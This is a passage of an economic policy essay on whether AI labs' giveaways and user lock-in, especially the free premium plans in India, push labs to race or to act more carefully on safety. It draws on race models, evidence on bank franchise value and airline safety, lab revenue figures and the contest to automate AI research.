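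The outcome is always more dangerous when there is more enmity between teams, and always safer when capability matters more. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, having more teams makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team that gambled.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that ignorance is never worse for safety than the alternatives, since a team that discovers it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to take risks. AI labs are closest to the last column because they can test each other's released models and read each other's user numbers, though they know less about each other's unreleased work.

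The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that there is one race with one winner, that all teams are equally hostile to each other, and that only the winner can cause a disaster.

### Lock-in as a larger prize

Giveaways affect this race through *e*. If users switch freely, a lab that falls behind can soon win them back with a better model, so second place is worth nearly as much as first. If users stay for years, the second-place lab's payoff of 1 − *e* is smaller. Lock-in therefore has the same effect as a larger prize for the winner. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and no team knowing any team's capability, including its own, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from zero to one half.

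In the model, *e* measures how bad losing to a competitor is compared with a disaster. If the disaster is a loss of control over powerful AI, hardly anyone would think losing chatbot users was nearly as bad, so *e* should be small for competition over users. With *e* = 0.05 and everyone informed, two teams with *μ* = 1 run a risk of about 5%, compared with 67% when *e* = 1.

The argument depends on companies weighing disasters differently from how a person would. Askell and colleagues argue that a company can't lose more than it owns, so it will probably give too little weight to catastrophes that would cost more than it could pay. A lab that depends on its assistant and owes its investors growth might fail if it lost the market or if it caused a disaster, so in purely financial terms its *e* could be close to 1. Google would still have its search business if Gemini came second, so its *e*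 should be lower. If this reading is right, the pressure is strongest on companies that have little else to sell. This reading also assumes that the people running a lab think only about its finances, which Askell and colleagues find implausible and treat as a worst case.

Lock-in could also reduce the number of teams. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs make it hard for a new firm to enter on a large scale, because it has to win over other firms' existing customers. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the danger depends on enmity (*e*) multiplied by the number of teams (*n*), so if lock-in doubled the enmity and drove out half the teams, the two effects would cancel. The argument that lock-in makes labs less careful therefore holds only if lock-in raises enmity well before it reduces the number of teams. This is plausible for now, since at least five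 large companies are still competing for users.

### Why labs might not agree to be careful

If haste endangers everyone, labs would all be better off slowing down together. Askell and colleagues explain why this may not happen. If one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, its competitors fall behind, so they cut theirs too. Each company ends up in about the same position as before, but all of them are building riskier systems. Economists call this a collective action problem, since each company acts in its own interest and the result is worse for all of them.

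Not every such problem hurts the public. In a price war, companies would also prefer that they all kept prices high, and customers gain because the companies can't coordinate. Competition through free assistants works the same way as long as the companies compete only on price. It harms the public if they also compete by taking risks that fall on other people.

Pharmaceutical companies also profit from being early, and Askell and colleagues ask why they don't neglect safety in the same way. The most likely reason is that regulators, courts and buyers make unsafe drugs expensive for the company that sells them. These forces were weaker in AI in 2019, when buyers could not easily judge whether a model was safe and the companies themselves found safety hard to measure. That has changed somewhat. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the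 risks of their most advanced models in 2025, and a few jurisdictions have started to turn such practices into law. Most of these practices remain voluntary.

Askell and colleagues give a condition for a company to stay careful. Let *p* be its confidence that its competitor will be careful too. Being careful pays *a* if the competitor does the same and *b* if it does not. Cutting corners pays *c* against a careful competitor and *d* against another that cuts corners. The company stays careful if

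*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Lock-in lowers *b*, because a careful lab that loses users to a hasty one doesn't get them back, and raises *c*, because the hasty lab keeps the users it gained. In an invented example with *a* = 10, *b* = 1, *c* = 9 and *d* = 4, a lab stays careful if it is more than 75% confident that its competitor will be careful too. If lock-in lowers *b* to 0 and raises *c* to 9.5, it has to be about 89% confident. Once *c* reaches 10, being careful isn't the better choice at any level of confidence.

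In this example each lab chooses once between two options, but real labs compete repeatedly and can be careful to different degrees. A lab that releases a model recklessly this year can expect its competitors to respond next year, which makes cooperation easier than in the example. But trust is harder to build when the leading labs are closely matched, because each gains more by breaking an agreement.

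Askell and colleagues also warn that being first may not be much of an advantage. A later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries found that latecomers often do better. They say their analysis covers the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage and no company yet has a secure lead.

### What connects the two contests

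Firms in the switching-cost model compete for customers with products they already know how to make, while teams in the race model have no customers and compete to build something new. So competition for users can drive the race only if several other conditions hold.

The argument assumes that users go to the lab with the newest model, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026) reports that Claude gains users when OpenAI releases a model and ChatGPT gains users when Anthropic does, and concludes that the contest is probably not zero-sum. This doesn't show that delaying a release is harmless. A release might attract publicity that benefits every assistant, and in a growing market all labs can gain users while one gains more. The market shares are harder to reconcile with the argument. The same analysis gives ChatGPT about 79% of the market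 and Claude less than 1%, although Anthropic's models are among the strongest. ChatGPT's free tier also runs on the smallest model in its line. Most free users seem to choose an assistant for its name, its convenience or its place on their phone, though they might leave if it fell far behind.

The argument also holds only if a lab gains speed by being less careful. A lab can attract users with money instead, and this may relieve the pressure to release early. Google reached Jio's customers through an 18-month subsidy, which didn't require Gemini to be the best assistant at the time. In March 2026, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* put OpenAI's expected cash burn for the year at $14 billion and blamed fierce competition for squeezing labs' profits. If labs compete mainly by spending, the result is large losses, and whether those losses reduce safety work is a separate question. The defenders'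 best reply is that subsidies cancel out. Once Airtel's customers, Jio's customers and everyone else had a free premium assistant, no company had a price advantage, and they were back to competing on what the assistants could do.

For the argument to hold, consumer users must also make up a large part of what labs are racing for. A lab might want to be first because of business customers, national prestige or the chance to speed up its own research with AI, and would then hurry even if nobody used its free assistant. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), for instance, models labs that compete for a commercial prize but leaves the income from serving customers out of their final payoff. A larger user base adds to the prize, but the argument holds only if it adds enough to change what a lab does.

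Finally, the haste must affect the work that prevents the harm in question. A lab in a hurry for users can shorten the product safety testing of the assistant it is about to release. But work on catastrophic risk also covers models that no customer has used. A lab could postpone a consumer release by a month without slowing its research on those models, and it could rush the research without releasing anything. Competition for users would weaken the precautions on those models only if the same deadlines governed the research and the release, for example because the model in training was due to become the next assistant.

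## The case that a large settled user base makes labs more careful

A lab with a large, settled user base has less to gain from rushing than a lab still trying to attract users. Most of its users will put up with a month's delay, so it doesn't need to match every rival release. It also expects years of income from them, which a bad enough failure could end. On this view, a lab is more careful once its users have settled, and the danger is greater before then.

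Economists developed the idea by studying banks, and they call what a company stands to lose its "franchise value", or "charter value" for a bank. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) defines this as the present value of the profits a firm expects to earn by staying in business, after covering all its costs, including a normal return to investors. By this definition, a company with a billion customers but no prospect of profit has no franchise value.

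### The price of a shortcut

In the earlier example, a paying user in India had a lifetime value of ₹3,361. At that value, 100 million such users are worth about ₹336 billion to a lab, or a little under $4 billion. If a serious failure would drive away half of them, each percentage point added to the risk of that failure has an expected cost of 0.01 × 0.5 × ₹336 billion, or about ₹1.7 billion. A shortcut that adds a point of risk and brings in less than that loses the lab money on average.

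In the same example, a month of extra testing lost the lab 100,000 potential customers, worth ₹336 million. A lab with 100 million paying users should skip that month only if skipping it adds less than 0.2 percentage points of risk. For a newcomer with one million paying users, each percentage point of risk costs about ₹17 million, so skipping the month pays unless it adds more than 20 points.

The highest risk worth taking in this example is

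*new users gained* / (*share of users lost in a failure* × *existing users*)

Lifetime value does not appear in the formula, because longer stays raise the value of a lab's existing users and the users it hopes to win in the same proportion. Lock-in alone therefore doesn't make a lab more careful; the lab must also have won most of its users already. When the free offers began in India in 2025, every lab was close to the newcomer's position there. Even a lab with 100 million paying users may still have many more to win. If it lost 10 million future subscribers to a month's delay, instead of 100,000, it would be back at the newcomer's 20 points.

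### Why competition makes banks gamble

In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) worked out when a bank prefers to be careful. In their model, a bank collects deposits and chooses between a prudent investment and a gamble. The gamble returns less on average but more when it succeeds. If it fails, the bank can't repay its depositors, and the regulator closes the bank. Deposit insurance covers the depositors, so the bank's owners keep the winnings from a successful gamble but pass most of the losses from a failed one to the insurer.

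The bank invests prudently as long as

*extra profit from gambling once* < (1 − *θ*) × *δ* × *V*

where *θ* is the chance that the gamble succeeds, *δ* is the discount factor, and *V* is the franchise value of a prudent bank. The right-hand side is the franchise value that the bank can expect to lose by gambling.

Some invented numbers show how competition affects this. Let the prudent investment return 10% a year. The gamble returns 14% with a probability of 0.8 and loses 30% otherwise, an average of about 5%. The discount factor is 0.9, and the bank uses no money of its own. For every ₹100 of deposits, the choice looks like this:

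| Interest paid to depositors | Yearly profit if prudent | Expected profit from a gamble | Extra profit from gambling | Franchise value | Expected loss of franchise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | ₹6 | ₹8 | ₹2 | ₹60 | ₹10.80 | Prudent |
| 8% | ₹2 | ₹4.80 | ₹2.80 | ₹20 | ₹3.60 | Prudent |
| 9% | ₹1 | ₹4 | ₹3 | ₹10 | ₹1.80 | Gamble |

The bank switches from the prudent investment to gambling when the interest rate it pays depositors rises above 8.4%. Competition pushes rates towards that point because banks attract depositors by offering higher rates. In the model, prudent banks that can set their own rates pay *α* × *ε* / (*ε* + 1), where *α* is the return on the prudent investment and *ε* measures how strongly deposits respond to the rate. With these numbers, every bank gambles once a 1% rise in a bank's rate (from 8% to 8.08%, say) increases its deposits by more than about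 5%.

Labs attract users with offers such as a free year or a better model on the free tier, much as banks attract depositors with interest. Users who rarely switch, like depositors who ignore small differences in interest, let a lab give away less and keep more profit, so it has more to lose.

Hellmann and colleagues also discuss how American banks, which faced a legal ceiling on deposit rates in the 1960s and 1970s, competed for customers with new branches, advertising and gifts such as toasters. The spending used up only part of the franchise value that the ceiling had created, because a bank stops spending when one more deposit costs as much as it earns, and it still profits on the deposits it attracted more cheaply.

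The free subscriptions in India look a lot like the toasters, so a defender of this view has to explain how labs that spend so much on winning users can have much left to protect. One answer is that money already spent no longer affects decisions. In Farrell and Klemperer's two-period example, the firms bid away the whole ₹60 profit before they earn it, yet the firm that wins the customer still has ₹60 to lose in the second period. A lab that spent heavily to win users can therefore still have good reason to be careful, provided that the giveaways eventually stop. If it has to keep giving its product away to hold its users, it has no future profit from them to protect.

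### What happened to real banks

An average of almost 100 American banks failed each year in the 1980s, the highest rate in fifty years, according to Demsetz and colleagues. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) asked why American banks ran into trouble in the early 1980s, after deposit insurance had worked well for most of its fifty years. He argued that growing competition had reduced the value of bank charters, and that banks responded by making riskier investments and holding less capital. The data in an earlier version of the paper (Keeley, 1988) cover 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986.

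Demsetz and colleagues tested the same idea on more than 100 bank holding companies, using data from 1986 to 1994. They measured franchise value by comparing a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, and risk by how much its share price moved from week to week. Companies with more franchise value were less risky. They held more capital and spread their loans more widely, though they were about as willing as other banks to make risky loans.

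Other researchers got mixed results, and Jie Gan's *Banking market structure and financial stability* (2004) explains why the question is hard to settle. A bank's market value includes the value of its government guarantee, which is worth more to a risky bank. Bad loans also lower a bank's market value directly, so risk and low value can go together even if franchise value and competition play no part.

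Gan avoided these problems by studying Texas savings and loan institutions, which specialise in home loans, when the state's property market collapsed in the mid-1980s. Falling oil prices and new federal tax laws caused the collapse, not the lenders themselves. Lenders with little franchise value tended to take more risk afterwards, while those with a lot tended to take less. Lenders in markets with fewer competitors also had higher franchise values.

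Later evidence points the same way. *Bank Risk Taking* compares banks by their market power over depositors, which is roughly how little a bank has to pay to keep its depositors. In the Great Recession, the third of banks with the most market power lost 0.83% of their assets on bad loans, compared with 1.33% for the third with the least.

The best support for this view is the evidence from banking, which covers both steps of the argument: that competition lowers franchise value, and that lower franchise value leads to more risk-taking. But that evidence concerns companies that mostly risk other people's money under a government guarantee. Labs are similar in one respect, since much of the harm from a reckless release would fall on outsiders.

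### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines are closer to labs in another way, because their customers can't easily judge how safe the product is. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents in a year with its operating margin in the previous year, which reduces the chance that the accidents caused any low profits. She controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, the share of international flights, the hazards of flying in Alaska and changes in safety over time.

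A rise of 7.6 percentage points in the margin went with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with an average 1980s record, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so it is unlikely that good managers produced both the profits and the safety.

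The link was strongest among smaller airlines. Rose found no clear effect among the largest, perhaps because federal inspectors watched them more closely or because they could more easily pay for safety in bad years. She also found no rise in accident risk after the government deregulated the industry in 1978 and opened it to more competition. If the leading labs are like the largest airlines, their profits may make little difference to how careful they are, but the labs do not face inspectors with comparable powers.

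But in a more recent study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen found that they were safest when they did either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Every 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident, possibly because managers close to a target trim safety spending to reach it. If labs behave similarly, a lab just short of a revenue goal may be more careless than one in serious trouble.

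Rose's result is also hard to apply to labs that give their assistants away. She measured profits, and the labs with the most users are not necessarily profitable, as OpenAI's cash burn shows. A lab that loses money on a large number of free users is more like a struggling airline than a prosperous one, at least until enough of those users pay or bring in advertising revenue.

### Who pays for a safer model

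Unlike banks and airlines, which deal with their own customers, labs also sell models to other companies that build them into products. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyses a market in which one lab (the provider) supplies several competing firms. In his example, the firms are travel agencies that use the lab's AI model in customer chatbots. A chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would hurt the agency's reputation. More safety training makes such accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

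The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Everyone looks ahead, so the provider chooses its safety spending knowing how it will affect the fees.

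Competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking customers from other firms. The firm counts those customers as a gain, but they aren't new to the industry. With five firms whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a firm gains 2.3 times as much from cutting its own costs as the industry does. If doubling the safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents, each firm wants about 50% more data than would maximise the industry's total profit.

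This partly counters the claim that competition always makes labs less careful. But Tsoy also finds that stronger competition can reduce total safety investment, because it lowers firms' profits and so reduces what they gain from improving the product.

The provider's safety training helps every firm, but the provider collects only part of the benefit through its fees. If the provider and the firms have equal bargaining power and each firm pays a flat subscription on top of the running costs, the provider gets ₹50 of every ₹100 that this training adds to the firms' profits. The firms would gain if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but each firm bargains alone. The provider may therefore spend less on safety than the industry as a whole would like.

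The kind of fee matters too. A per-token charge raises the firm's cost per sale, so it sells less and loses ground to its competitors. In the example with five firms, every rupee the provider collects this way costs the firm about ₹1.17, and the provider's share of the ₹100 falls to about ₹43. A flat subscription doesn't change how much the firm sells, which leaves more profit to share. The provider then keeps more of the value its safety work creates, so it invests more in it.

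Tsoy's appendix models a market with several AI providers, in which firms find it hard to switch from one to another. Competition among the providers lowers their fees but does not change how much they invest in safety. In this model, at least, locking in business customers does not make a provider more careful.

The model covers ordinary errors such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more training data. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model's conclusions apply only to product safety.

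Tsoy doesn't consider assistants that are free to consumers, but his model suggests how their providers might behave. The provider in his model suffers no loss of reputation and, in the main version, isn't liable for accidents. It invests in safety only because a safer AI model earns higher fees. If the price were fixed at zero, the provider would lose this reward and invest no more than the minimum in safety.

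Real labs also gain from keeping free users, who may later subscribe or see advertisements, and a scandal could drive away both users and advertisers. These gains are usually smaller than those from keeping subscribers, though. If one free user in twenty eventually subscribes, a lab that loses a free user loses about ₹168 in expected subscription income, compared with ₹3,361 for a subscriber. A lab might still make its free assistant safe because paying companies demand a safe model and everyone benefits from the same training. Free users benefit less from this if they get a different, smaller model, as they do on ChatGPT.

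### What users can see and punish

A franchise makes a lab careful only if the lab could lose it by being careless. In banking, customers were never the main threat to the franchise. Demsetz and colleagues point out that insured depositors have little reason to withdraw their money when a bank takes more risk. In the model by Hellmann and colleagues, a regulator inspects every bank's accounts at the end of each period and closes any bank that can't repay its depositors. American labs need no equivalent of a banking licence, so the threat has to come from users, courts or investors.

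Users can see whether an assistant is polite or refuses a request, but not whether a lab skipped a test before releasing the model. Rose notes that when airlines know more about their own safety than customers do, they may invest the wrong amount in it. Airline crashes make the news, whereas harm from an assistant often happens in private conversations. If only one failure in ten became public, the expected cost of an extra percentage point of risk in the earlier example would fall from ₹1.7 billion to about ₹170 million, less than the ₹336 million the lab would gain by skipping the month of testing.

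Lock-in causes a similar problem, because whatever keeps users from leaving for a better model can also keep them from leaving after a scandal. The example assumed that a failure would drive away half the users. If only 5% left, the cost of a point of risk would again fall to about ₹170 million, and the shortcut would be profitable.

Defenders can reply that users tolerate small disappointments but leave over large ones. Suppose a user values the time and history she would lose by switching at ₹500. She won't switch to a new model that is worth ₹200 more to her, but she will switch if the assistant leaks her private conversations and avoiding another leak is worth ₹2,000 to her. Moderate switching costs would then keep users from leaving over rivals' routine releases, but not over serious failures. This is the most favourable case for the argument, and it depends on users finding out about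 failures and considering them serious.

A large settled user base does not do much to make a lab more careful about catastrophes, since a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a disaster would cost society ₹100 trillion and wipe out the lab's whole ₹336 billion franchise. An extra percentage point of risk then costs the lab about ₹3.4 billion in expected losses and society ₹1 trillion, roughly 300 times as much. A larger franchise would narrow this gap but leave most of it. The franchise might not suffer at all if nobody could trace the disaster to the lab, for example if the attacker had used several models to plan it.

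The banking evidence also suggests that lock-in could make some labs more reckless. The Texas lenders with the poorest prospects tended to take more risk when the market collapsed. If most people settle on one or two assistants, labs without a large user base to protect have little to lose and few users left to win by ordinary means. A struggling lab might then risk everything to be the first to build a much more powerful model, which would be no less dangerous than one built by a lab with many users.

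## The case that giveaways have little to do with safety

People who think that giveaways have little effect on safety point out that models go out of date too fast to lock users in, that businesses provide most of the labs' income, and that the labs see automating AI research as the contest that matters. If they are right, a government ban on free phone bundles would save the labs some money but have little other effect.

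### Models go out of date in months

GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship model for about four months, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that OpenAI probably did not earn back the cost of developing GPT-5 in those four months.

OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for each model, so Sevilla and colleagues counted everything the company sold during GPT-5's four months, older models included. Monthly revenue passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by December, which suggests an average of about $1.5 billion and a total of $6 billion. Press reports put OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 at 33%, which implies that it spent about $8.8 billion on inference that year. Sevilla and colleagues assigned part of this to the four months in proportion to revenue, which left a gross profit of about $2 billion.

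They estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on computing and $4.6 billion on staff. Any rule for charging a share of this to GPT-5 is partly arbitrary. They counted only the spending from the mid-April release of o3, an earlier model, to the release of GPT-5, which came to about $5 billion. At $500 million of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months as the flagship to earn that back.

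The estimate is rough, but the gap between gross profit and research spending is wide. Given the uncertainty in the margin alone, gross profit could be between $1.5 billion and $2.7 billion. The research figure could be too low, since work on earlier models also contributed to GPT-5, or too high, since some of the spending will benefit later ones. Sevilla and colleagues also included GPT-5.2, which replaced GPT-5, in a second estimate. By early March 2026 the two models' combined gross profit was about $4 billion, but research spending had risen to more than $7 billion. Gross profit also leaves out staff, marketing and administration. After those costs, OpenAI roughly broke even, before counting research spending or the roughly one-fifth of revenue it reportedly owed Microsoft.

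A leading model therefore loses its lead quickly, but a free year can still keep users, because new models arrive in the same app. An Indian user who claimed ChatGPT Go on the first day of the offer, in November 2025, saw OpenAI replace its flagship model five weeks later, and the new one appeared beside her old conversations. One model stayed on top for four months, but users can stay with an app far longer. ChatGPT's audience kept growing over those four months, even though a competitor had caught up with its model.

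GPT-5's quick replacement also fits the argument that competition for users makes labs hurry. GPT-5.2 reportedly came out of a "code red" at OpenAI, an emergency effort to respond to competitors. This counts against strong lock-in, since a company sure of keeping its users would have had less cause for alarm, but it also suggests that OpenAI minded losing them.

### Businesses pay most of the bills

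If consumer users drove the race, a lab with few of them would have less reason to hurry. Anthropic comes closest to being such a lab. Customers who pay for each use of its models provided about 83% of its revenue in 2025 and about 80% in the first half of 2026, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an analysis of the company's share prospectus by the Chinese technology site 极客公园. Subscriptions made up the rest. Some individual programmers pay per use and companies on team plans pay by subscription, so the split doesn't exactly separate consumers from businesses, but personal subscriptions must still be less than a fifth of revenue.

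More than 11,900 Anthropic customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Business users without Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of business users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much. One of these heavy users brings in about as much revenue as 300 Indian subscribers to ChatGPT Go.

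OpenAI has moved the same way. On 4 November 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, said that most of its revenue now came from sales to businesses, though he gave no exact share. OpenAI had trailed Anthropic among business customers in the first half of the year, and its business revenue overtook its consumer revenue after it launched GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*.

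| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of revenue | Customers who pay by use, about 80% in the first half of 2026 | Sales to businesses, more than half by November 2026 |
| Share of the chatbot market | Less than 1% | About 79% |
| Giveaways | A free tier, but none of the Indian offers of 2025 | A free tier, a free year of ChatGPT Go in India, and trials through Revolut and for the US military |
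| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $567 million | $10.9 billion |

OpenAI has a mass audience but less revenue than Anthropic. It reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

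Anthropic has moved quickly. By November it had committed about $895 billion to future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company launched a more powerful model in September while several of its executives were calling for the industry to slow down. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

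Business customers may also put more competitive pressure on a lab than free users, who seem to care less about having the best model. Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract and could leave at any time. Its revenue grew from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, which Mowshowitz considered a slowdown and attributed partly to a period when Anthropic's models were less impressive than its rivals'. However, Sevilla and colleagues describe business deals as stickier, so one weak quarter may not be much evidence.

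The comparison shows that a lab can hurry without a mass audience, so giveaways cannot be the only cause of racing. It is weaker evidence that they are a minor cause, because two companies are a tiny sample and these two differ in other ways. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements over its direction and governance, and a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Also, if OpenAI releases a model early to keep its consumers, Anthropic may have to respond to keep its programmers, and both would then be hurrying because of consumers. A fair test would need a lab whose competitors gave nothing away, and no such lab exists.

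### The contest to automate AI research

A lab that could hand its research to its own AI might improve much faster than competitors that still relied on people, so a small lead could become a huge one. Anthropic calls this handover "closing the loop". According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI agents could become capable enough to build and train models themselves, and Claude would then continuously improve its own successors.

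The leading labs take the idea seriously. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as Sevilla and colleagues note. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance at more than 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Information reported that OpenAI had sponsored a conference on the subject and that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million to pursue it.

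If this is the prize, a lab would race for it even without consumer users. Anthropic's prospectus partly supports this reading. In the 26 October 2026 version, the company told investors that its success depended in large part on developing the best "frontier intelligence", meaning the most capable models, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). It also wrote that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", as quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Mowshowitz summarised the core business plan as closing the loop, and added that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. His wording is much stronger than the passages from Anthropic that Mills and Nolan quoted.

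On 2 November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy, which it defines as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company announced it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), the company also admitted that it had failed to notice earlier accelerations when they happened, and that faster research could outpace its work on safeguards. It does not expect to be able to let Claude design new models safely without meaningful human supervision.

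A prospectus is imperfect evidence of a company's motives, because lawyers list any risk that shareholders might later sue over, and a company selling shares gains from sounding close to a breakthrough. But a company that depended on its consumer audience would presumably also want investors to know the size of that audience, and Anthropic left out even its number of monthly users.

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues can illustrate this argument. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and everyone informed, the probability of disaster is *e* − *e*²/3, where *e* measures how bad it is to lose. Suppose, using invented values, that the contest to automate research alone sets *e* at 0.8 and that consumer lock-in adds 0.05. The risk rises from about 59% to 61%, whereas the same 0.05 adds about five percentage points when consumers are the only prize. Consumer lock-in therefore adds less risk when labs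 are already racing for something bigger, but it still adds some. Adding the two values assumes that the prizes are separate.

This argument covers only catastrophic risk, since a free chatbot can give someone dangerous advice regardless of what the labs are racing for. Even for catastrophic risk, free assistants would matter if they brought a lab money, data or customers it would otherwise lack.

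### What a mass audience still contributes

The obvious reply is that consumer users help pay for the bigger contest, because investors often accept years of losses from a company that is growing fast. Sevilla and colleagues give the example of Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion in a single quarter, so it needs investors who will accept losses, and its more than a billion weekly users give them a good reason to.

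Recent events only partly support this. OpenAI cut its target for a private funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments, according to 金融界's *OpenAI总裁确认2027年上市* (2026). The article attributes the difficulty to falling prices for AI shares and tokens, and to competition for the same money from Anthropic's planned share sale. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October with a far smaller audience. Investors will therefore back a lab that has few consumers, though OpenAI might still have raised less without its billion users.

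Consumers also supply data. Labs generally promise not to train on business customers' data by default, so consumer conversations may matter more to research than their share of revenue suggests. But for automating AI research, records of long programming tasks are probably more useful than the requests for recipes and homework help that a phone bundle mostly brings in.

The best evidence for the reply comes from Anthropic. According to 极客公园, the company told investors that Claude had spread largely through software developers and other professionals who started using it on their own and then persuaded their employers to buy it. This lets Anthropic keep a smaller sales force, and it records the cost of free users' computing as a sales and marketing expense. It also warned that competitors with stronger consumer businesses could win over these individuals, which would cost it the starting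 point for its business sales.

So even the lab that earns least from consumers worries about losing them. But it worries mostly about programmers, analysts and researchers, whom a lab can reach without giving a premium plan to everyone with a phone contract. A bundle like Jio's, which went first to customers aged 18 to 25, might help the lab in this way only when those customers start work and their employers ask which assistant to buy.

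## Whether users stay when the free offer ends

The arguments that lock-in makes labs race and that it makes them careful both depend on users staying once a lab has won them. India is a useful test because three companies gave away premium plans there for a fixed period, and two of those periods have begun to end. It is too early to tell how many Indians will pay, but a field experiment on search engines helps explain why people stay with a product that someone else chose for them.

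### India during the free year

Around the end of 2025, about 73 million people in India used ChatGPT each day, seven times as many as a year earlier and more than twice as many as in the United States. This estimate comes from the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower, cited in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Perplexity Premium Plans Go Free In India*. It amounts to roughly one in ten of India's approximately 730 million smartphone users.

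The giveaway can explain only part of this growth, because OpenAI had made ChatGPT Go free only weeks before, and ChatGPT's worldwide audience was already growing fast by then. The effect of a free offer is easier to see at Perplexity, whose deal with Airtel began in July. India's share of Perplexity's daily users rose from 7% to more than a third within a year. If Perplexity's audience elsewhere stayed the same size, its Indian audience grew more than sixfold.

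Free plans attract many people who try a product once and forget about it. In November 2025, about 46% of ChatGPT's monthly users in India opened the app daily, compared with 20% for Perplexity and 14% for Gemini. ChatGPT's users had mostly sought it out, while many of Perplexity's had received it with a phone plan, and Gemini came preinstalled on new Samsung phones. Jio's offer of Google AI Pro was only days old when November began, so it is too early to judge that bundle by Gemini's 14%.

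The ranking fits the idea that people use an assistant more when they chose it themselves. It doesn't show that choosing an assistant makes people use it more, since people who expect to need one every day are also more likely to go looking for one. It also measures only how often people open an app within a month, so it wouldn't show whether someone who opened ChatGPT every day in November had moved to Gemini by March.

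### When the free year ended

Airtel customers' free Perplexity plans began to expire in July 2026. A month later, Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) reported that Perplexity's downloads in India had fallen sharply, but use was holding up and revenue was rising.

This is less encouraging for Perplexity than it sounds. Use had little time to fall by August, because anyone who claimed the plan in the autumn of 2025 still had it for free. Revenue can also rise sharply when hardly anyone pays. If 10 million people claimed the plan and one in 200 then bought it at the list price of ₹17,000 a year, Perplexity would earn ₹850 million a year from the group, up from nothing, although 99.5% had declined to pay. On the other hand, the fall in downloads is weak evidence about lock-in, because downloads mostly count new users and the offer that attracted them was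 over.

ChatGPT Go is a larger test, but it has barely started. Each subscriber's free year runs from the day they signed up, so the ₹399 charges will begin at different times over many months. None of the three companies appears to have published the share of free users who went on to pay, or how long they kept paying. OpenAI's first-month figures will overstate how many users stay, because some people will forget to cancel, pay in November, notice the charge and leave in December.

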